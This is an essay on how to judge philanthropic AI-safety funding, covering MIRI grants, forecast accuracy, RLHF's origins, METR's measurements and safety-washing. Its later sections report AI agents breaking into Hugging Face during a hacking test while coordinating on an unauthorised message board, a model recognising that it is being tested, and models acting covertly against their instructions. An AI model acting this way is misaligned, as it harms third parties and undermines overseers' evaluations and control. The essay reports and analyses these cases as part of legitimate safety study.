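One enthusiastic review means less if a funder has asked many people. If each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of greatly overrating a mediocre piece of work, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. However, none of the outside reviewers in 2016 had seen logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, and a funder looking for hits can reasonably care more about one excellent researcher's enthusiasm than about the average opinion. But MIRI ran a secret research programme during the three years of the new grant,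 so outside experts could hardly have repeated the 2016 review.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors not to support MIRI, partly because it lacked feedback loops. On the day MIRI announced the 2016 grant, he published *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He explained that hits-based giving depends on many judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. He had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying about these risks and hadn't bothered to publish them, but he stopped believing this as he got to know the field. He had also come to put less weight on measurable results and feedback loops.

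He deserves credit for explaining this in public, but he changed his mind because of conversations and arguments, not because any safety project had succeeded. That same year, he wrote that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that a rule against taking advice from friends would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. These friends may have taught him something true, or spending time with them may have made their beliefs seem more normal, and we can't tell which from his account.

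### Scoring a funder's forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff also made forecasts about their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. They had made 2,850 of these forecasts by March 2022 (Prieto, 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false.

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only 13% better than that baseline.

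The staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events they considered 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. Events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but only eight scored forecasts were in that range. The staff were much worse at telling in advance which events would happen. Prieto suggests haste as one reason, since they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

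Staff usually scored their own forecasts, which may have made the results look better than they were. A more basic limitation is that many forecasts were about steps, such as hiring analysts or opening an office in another country, that a grantee can take without changing anything in the world. Forecasts about distant effects would be more informative but are hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts were often too vague to check.

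Publishing forecasts at least lets outsiders challenge them. GiveWell (2024) includes forecasts with its published grants and has put some of the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to get other people's opinions.

### Looking back at old grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) judges the grants from two of the fund's early rounds at least two years after they were made. Sempere searched online for what each grantee had produced and compared it with what one might have expected.

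| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, but in his table 11 of 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Those 11 grants received 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants he could find little about raises the rate to 65%.

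These figures are much too high to be a hit rate. A $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow counted as a success because, according to its organiser, the centre had survived and become financially independent. A $39,000 grant went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Sempere rated it more successful than expected because Miles's average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere could not tell whether the videos had brought any researchers or donors into the field.

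Sempere kept most of his individual judgements private because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken a risk in good faith. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Both decisions are understandable, but they make his results harder to check.

Asking grantees what they achieved produces more detail, but some don't answer. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the blogger Scott Alexander follows up on small grants he had arranged for science, policy and AI projects. Of the first 24 grantees on his list, six sent no new report, perhaps because his email went to spam. One had found the project harder than expected and returned the money.

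Some outcomes were hard to judge even when the facts were clear. One grant supported a campaign to let Seattle voters approve of as many candidates as they liked in primary elections. The proposal failed, but a rival reform unexpectedly passed. The city council had put the rival on the ballot, possibly to prevent any change at all. Alexander was not sure whether to call the result a success.

Funders who are raising money have a reason to choose flattering measures. Manifund gives individuals budgets to spend on AI safety grants, and argued in a 2026 appeal that a few successes can prove the programme's value. In 2023 it gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with another organisation and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its own grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than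 the $5.2 million the programme has spent in total. That figure reflects how much Coefficient hopes the group will achieve, so it will be wrong if Coefficient has misjudged Timaeus.

Coefficient's retrospectives are more candid. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Alexander Berger looks back on more than $4 billion of grants and regrets not funding work on lead poisoning sooner. He used to expect the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but now thinks those in between, such as policy advocacy, can be just as good. Coefficient also admits that its grants for genetically altering mosquitoes have not yet saved any lives, and that governments never authorised most of the pandemic funding its grantees argued for. However, it presents AI safety as a success and names no disappointments in that field. It also gives no full count of its grants and their results, so readers cannot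 calculate a success rate from these accounts.

Even a good record may not predict future results, because the people who earned it can leave. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it in 2026 instead of passing on the name. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

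### Paying after success

A donor can avoid much of this guesswork by paying only for results. The donor can offer a prize for a goal announced in advance, or use retroactive funding to reward work that has already proved useful, even if nobody had asked for it. Either way, someone else has to pay for the work first, and loses the money if it fails.

If a project costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of success, investors will break even on average only if success earns them $1 million. A donor who made 20 such grants would also spend $1 million and expect one success, so paying afterwards saves nothing if the donor chooses projects as well as investors do. It may cost more, because investors will want compensation for the risk and the wait. But paying afterwards protects donors from their own bad judgement. If the real chance of success is 1%, a grantmaker will spend an average of $5 million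 per success, while a donor who promised $1 million for a success will still pay only that, and the investors will bear the loss.

Researchers without investors are in a worse position, because they can't spread the risk over many projects. Investors also have to trust the donor. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the donor will still have the money and keep the promise, they will need a reward of $2 million. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund gave them good reason to worry about this.

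Prizes work best when judges can easily check an answer, such as a mathematical proof. Judges can't easily tell whether a project has made a future disaster less likely. In 2016, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that if it had more money than its research needed, it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety.

Rewarding success can also encourage dangerous projects. A project might be equally likely to make AI safer or, by the same amount, more dangerous. Its expected value is zero, so a careful grantmaker would turn it down. But investors may want to fund it, because they will profit if it goes well and lose only their stake if it goes badly. To discourage them, the donor would have to refuse to reward good results that could easily have been bad, which requires estimating the original chances, the guesswork the donor wanted to avoid.

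### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The expected-value formula lets a donor justify almost any grant by multiplying a tiny chance of success by a large enough benefit. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him much more later. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising his offer until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

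AI safety is especially open to this reasoning because human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, a $1 million grant with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives on average, at $100 each. Berger says that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000, so the grant looks 50 times more cost-effective. But nobody could show that the chance was one in a trillion rather than a million times smaller, or rule out that the grant was slightly more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

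Some of MIRI's supporters told Karnofsky that even an "infinitesimal chance" that MIRI was right justified a donation. In 2012 Karnofsky rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that leading people at MIRI seemed to reject it too.

His solution was to combine each estimate with what donors already know about charities in general, and to give less weight to estimates with large errors. Suppose charities' benefits per dollar follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If an evaluator estimates one charity's benefit at 4, with a typical error of 1, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and the average, at 2.5. If the estimate for a second charity is 100, with a typical error of 50, it gets so little weight that the best guess is only 1.04, and the first charity ranks higher.

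A donor who assumes that charities' impact follows a bell curve will treat enormous successes as practically impossible, and would have ignored even an accurate forecast of the Green Revolution. This is a problem for hits-based giving, which depends on such successes. If a few charities really do achieve thousands of times more than the average, donors should discount large estimates of impact less. How much less depends on how common such successes are, which the history of philanthropy cannot settle while the number of failures is unknown.

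Most hits-based grants don't depend on such tiny probabilities. A 5% chance of success is an ordinary gamble, and even a minute chance can be reasonable if the grant is part of a plausible larger effort. If 10,000 grants together reduced the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, each would reduce it by an average of one in a million. A donor can at least look for evidence about whether the whole effort could achieve the one-point reduction.

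Coefficient Giving also divides its money among several worldviews instead of giving everything to the one with the highest stakes. If the argument about distant generations turns out to be unsound, only part of the money will have been spent on the basis of it.

### Checks that a donor can set in advance

Donors who accept long odds can learn faster by checking the steps that must come before a hit. For example, a new safety method may have a 40% chance of working in the laboratory, then a 40% chance that an AI company adopts it, and then a 30% chance that it prevents serious harm. Its overall chance of success is 4.8%, so ten such projects without a hit would be no surprise. But if those figures are right, the chance that all ten fail in the laboratory is only 0.6%, so ten laboratory failures would be strong evidence that the donor's estimates are too high.

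A donor who stops paying when a project fails one of these tests also saves money. If the three stages cost the same, the average project costs 52% of the full price. But some good research fails at first. A strict rule would have ended work on RNA vaccines in the mid-1990s, long before it succeeded.

The tests should also be hard to pass without making real progress. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's first grants and expected to take part in selecting the projects. A member of its staff later judged that it had done so in most of the ways it expected. That is a fair check on how the partnership worked, but it does not measure the quality of the research.

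Independent reviewers are hard to find in a field where many experts know one another. In 2017, Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI's staff. Since August of that year, it has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with, though its policy was still to disclose them to the people deciding on a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-Process, which draws on several reviewers without requiring them to agree. The reviewers rank the projects, and each donor decides how much to rely on each reviewer. A strange project can therefore get money if one trusted reviewer ranks it highly. The Long-Term Future Fund is distributing most of its remaining money this way, but a reader of its closing announcement pointed out that many recipients will probably be friends or former colleagues of the people making the decisions.

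A stopping rule is also weak if the donor alone decides when it applies. In 2016 Open Philanthropy warned MIRI that it would probably stop renewing its support after two or three years unless the case for the research became stronger. It didn't say what would count as a stronger case, and a year later it accepted one very positive review as enough for a much larger grant. The rule would have been stricter if Open Philanthropy had chosen the reviewers and the standard at the start, and given those reviewers access to MIRI's secret work.

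## Has philanthropically funded safety research changed AI?

Successful AI safety research prevents accidents, which makes its effect hard to observe. If a new safeguard halved the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, the chance of going five years without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%. A donor who saw five years without an accident would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the safeguard worked.

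An evaluator has to look for changes in practice, such as a company spending money on a method or, better still, delaying or changing a product because of it. The change also has to make AI safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changed how the whole industry trains its models, but people who worry about AI still disagree about whether it made AI safer.

### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

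Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward when it does well. The reward is easy to define in chess, where the program either wins or doesn't, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how a program could learn the reward from people's choices.

Their program tried out movements for a simulated robot, or moves in a video game. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The program was then trained to do what the reward model scored highly, which produced new clips for the person to compare.

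The reward model gives each clip a score, and the gap between two scores determines its prediction:

chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores two points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. If they keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Chess ratings predict game results in a similar way.

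Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. They cite academic work on learning from people's ratings from as early as 2009, and their algorithm follows the same basic approach as one from 2012. Their contribution was to make this approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks, with people judging less than 1% of what the program did.

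OpenAI completed its first project applying RLHF to language models in 2019. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to continue a text, so it might respond to a request by writing more requests. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings to score answers. The researchers then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

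The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When answers were supposed to use only information from a supplied text, the new models' answers included invented information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). The new models did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed users' instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

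In November 2022, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, which it had trained by the same methods on conversations instead of single requests.

### Who paid for RLHF?

Donations paid for part of the first step and very little of the rest. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at OpenAI, which then relied on donations, and the other three worked at DeepMind, which Google owned. Open Philanthropy had announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI three months before the paper. But *OpenAI — General Support*, from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, notes that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. The grant was not specifically for RLHF, so donors who wanted safety research were also paying for more capable AI.

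Paul Christiano, who led the early work, had also received a grant as a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, the Future of Life Institute gave him $50,000 to study how an AI system's decisions could reflect a person's wishes when direct human control becomes too expensive. Elon Musk funded the grant programme, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it judged that there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*). Christiano's grant topic is close to RLHF, but this does not show that the grant led to the 2017 paper.

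Donors helped to pay for a demonstration with robots and video games, but companies paid to turn it into a product. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had investors and paying customers, and it trained the model largely on requests that customers had typed into its test site. This training needed less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, but only because it started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on Microsoft's machines. ChatGPT was also trained in Microsoft's data centres.

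### Safer, or easier to sell?

Supporters of RLHF can point to it as a safety method that worked outside the laboratory. Before it, companies had few good ways to train a language model to avoid insults or invented facts. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. RLHF was also the first step in a longer plan, which Christiano defends in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post from early 2023. He says that most researchers before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in how such training might go wrong. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would study its failures and build something better.

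Critics answer that the same research made AI much easier to sell. One commenter on Christiano's post argues that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimates the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

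Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a better model than the original GPT-3. He also thought that training a model only to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well. The InstructGPT experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because contractors preferred the RLHF model to one trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much better the answers were, or whether the public would have noticed.

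They also disagreed about whether other companies would soon have used RLHF anyway. The critic said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. That overlooks DeepMind, which published a chatbot trained with human feedback two months before ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving, one of its leading researchers, had earlier run the language work at OpenAI. The safety researchers who developed the method were largely the ones who spread it, which makes their influence look larger, whether it was good or bad.

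Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they put numbers on the claim. The critic guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. He thought his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by only a few days. The critic expected more harm, reasoning that money spent directly on building AGI speeds it up more than money spent on ordinary AI products. Nobody has a good way to check any of these guesses.

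If other companies would have adopted RLHF a year later anyway, its inventors are responsible for only a year of its harm and benefit. Christiano accepts this and says that most science matters because it makes useful things happen sooner. The argument therefore depends on what safety researchers learned in that time. They learned something about the method's weaknesses. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers. This is a harmless example of a serious problem. The training rewards answers that people like, which may not be true or safe. The problem gets worse as AI systems take on work that people can't easily judge.

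RLHF has almost stopped counting as safety research. The AI safety dataset's count of papers about RLHF rose about 70-fold between 2021 and 2025. But the dataset lists no grants for "reward modelling", the older name for the safety work behind RLHF, and its last event under that subject is from 2017. An evaluator who looked only at grants and projects labelled as safety work would miss the most widely used method that safety researchers have helped to create.

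### METR's measurements

METR is still a charity and sells no AI model. Its best-known product is a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that take them from seconds to many hours. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long each task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours.

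A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, but it still fails half of such tasks, so its horizon does not mean that it can replace a person for half a day. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each has a clear goal that METR can score. The measure's main advantage is that it puts old and new models on one scale. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, one of 214 minutes. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days. In March METR published a correction that reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

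The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours" and warned in May 2026 that measurements above that are unreliable with its current tasks. Very few of these tasks take a person that long. If a model solves almost all of them, METR can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to half, and passing or failing one or two long tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

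The UK government's AI Security Institute and independent forecasters use METR's data to estimate how fast AI is improving. Anthropic also cites METR's trend in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). This is good evidence that METR has changed how people talk about AI progress, but much weaker evidence that it has made AI safer, since a company can also use a trend showing rapid progress to impress investors.

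### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate, and they spent a total of six days at its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

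OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because guarding the solutions more closely would not stop agents that are looking for something else. An outside investigation that only confirmed OpenAI's account would have been much less useful.

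The investigation's independence is open to dispute. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But OpenAI decided whom to admit and on what terms. One reader, in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. METR can investigate only when invited, whereas the Board can demand evidence and publish findings that an airline dislikes.

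METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder also reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR's one investigation by invitation is a promising start, and if companies make such recording and review routine, METR will have a strong claim to have changed their practice.

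### Have companies and governments adopted the methods?

Some of the clearest evidence for METR's influence is in AI companies' safety policies. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, it thanked the team that became METR for its advice. The following May, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic's revised policy dropped a pledge to stop development if safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

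The same revision called for independent reviewers. Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's six days at OpenAI are an obvious model for this, though Amodei and Altman may have been responding to the summer's incidents and to political pressure. The pledges are too recent to judge, but two useful tests will be whether evaluators can publish unwelcome findings without permission and whether a company ever holds back a model because of them.

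Governments have adopted methods and hired people from donor-funded safety research. Britain set up its institute in 2023 with £100 million, far more than any evaluation charity has had. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack. Christiano is now head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. Without years of donor support for the field, the American government probably could not have found many people with his experience.

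The two institutes have also changed their purpose somewhat. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one took its present title. The new American administration found security and standards easier to support than warnings about extinction. The change would please a donor who mainly feared hackers with powerful AI, but might be less welcome to one who feared that AI systems would escape human control. The tests of hacking skill are relevant to both fears.

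Mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, has had a more mixed reception. Anthropic uses it to check models before release. In May 2026 the company described a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. This is useful because a model might behave better in a test than with customers.

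Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, according to Transformer. In March 2025 its team announced that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into recognisable concepts, had done worse than a much simpler technique at detecting users with harmful intentions. The team moved away from trying to explain a whole model and towards methods that help with a specific practical problem. It is healthy for the field that the team compared a fashionable method with a plain one and changed course. The result is also a warning to donors who were counting on interpretability to make advanced AI trustworthy.

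Philanthropy can't claim much credit for interpretability in any case, since donors have spent little on the research itself.

### Safety work inside the companies

Most of the safety methods in wide use came from companies or needed a company's help. Outside researchers can propose ways to train or monitor a model, but only the company can apply them before the model is released to millions of users. According to Transformer, many researchers feel that their work is less relevant without access to the latest models. However, some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

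Commercial pressure has also grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was relatively well insulated from it and that there was still room for research without an obvious commercial use. He suspects that such research is harder to do now. Companies will support methods that make a chatbot more pleasant even if no charity does, so donors' money is better spent on tests that might delay the chatbot's release, which have less support inside companies.

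Safety non-profits and AI developers can work well together. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation non-profit, tested a way of training models not to act covertly against their instructions. The training reduced covert actions about 30-fold but did not eliminate them. Apollo knew how to detect this behaviour, and OpenAI had the models and the means to retrain them.

### Did safety donors help to start the race?

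The harshest critics think AI safety organisations' main achievement was helping to found the companies they now warn about. DeepMind's founders met their first investor through MIRI's conference. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to Google, and Open Philanthropy funded it and improved its reputation among people who worried about AI. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and a main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Although his money was an investment rather than a gift, it came from the same small circle.

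As soon as Open Philanthropy announced its grant, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was drawing attention and money away from organisations such as MIRI that worked directly on the dangers of superintelligence. He suspected that these organisations would find it harder to raise funds in the long run.

Hoffman was wrong about the money, at least for the field as a whole. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, and it roughly doubled even without the OpenAI grant. By 2021 it had nearly doubled again, and MIRI received several million dollars over those years. Hoffman was more nearly right about attention, since many talented people who wanted to make AI safe went to work for companies that were building it.

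Philanthropic donors gained some influence over OpenAI, but it did not last. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes its grant to OpenAI as the start of a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky would help oversee safety and governance from OpenAI's board. He left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year. She and other directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned.

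Critics also say that safety research makes AI companies look responsible. In what Transformer calls "safety-washing", company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, point to their safety teams, and conclude that they must build it before somebody worse does. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas an AI company can present the danger as a reason to trust the company. A charity that tests the company's models may make it look more responsible even if the tests are honest, especially if the company releases every model regardless of the results.

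The usual reply is that other people would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it is better if some of those in charge are worried about it. This argument has some merit. Google already had the main technical ingredients, and a company whose leaders had never thought about the risks would probably not have invited METR in. Christiano adds that it seems unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it do what people want, because the progress could come later and more suddenly, when companies realised how capable their systems already were.

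But the reply depends on safety-minded companies behaving differently from others even when that puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators, which supports the reply, but it has also dropped the pledge to pause. Nor does the reply justify every contribution to the race. If each new company enters because it thinks its rivals are careless, and its entry makes them hurry, the companies can all sincerely believe they are making AI safer while together reducing the time available to do so.
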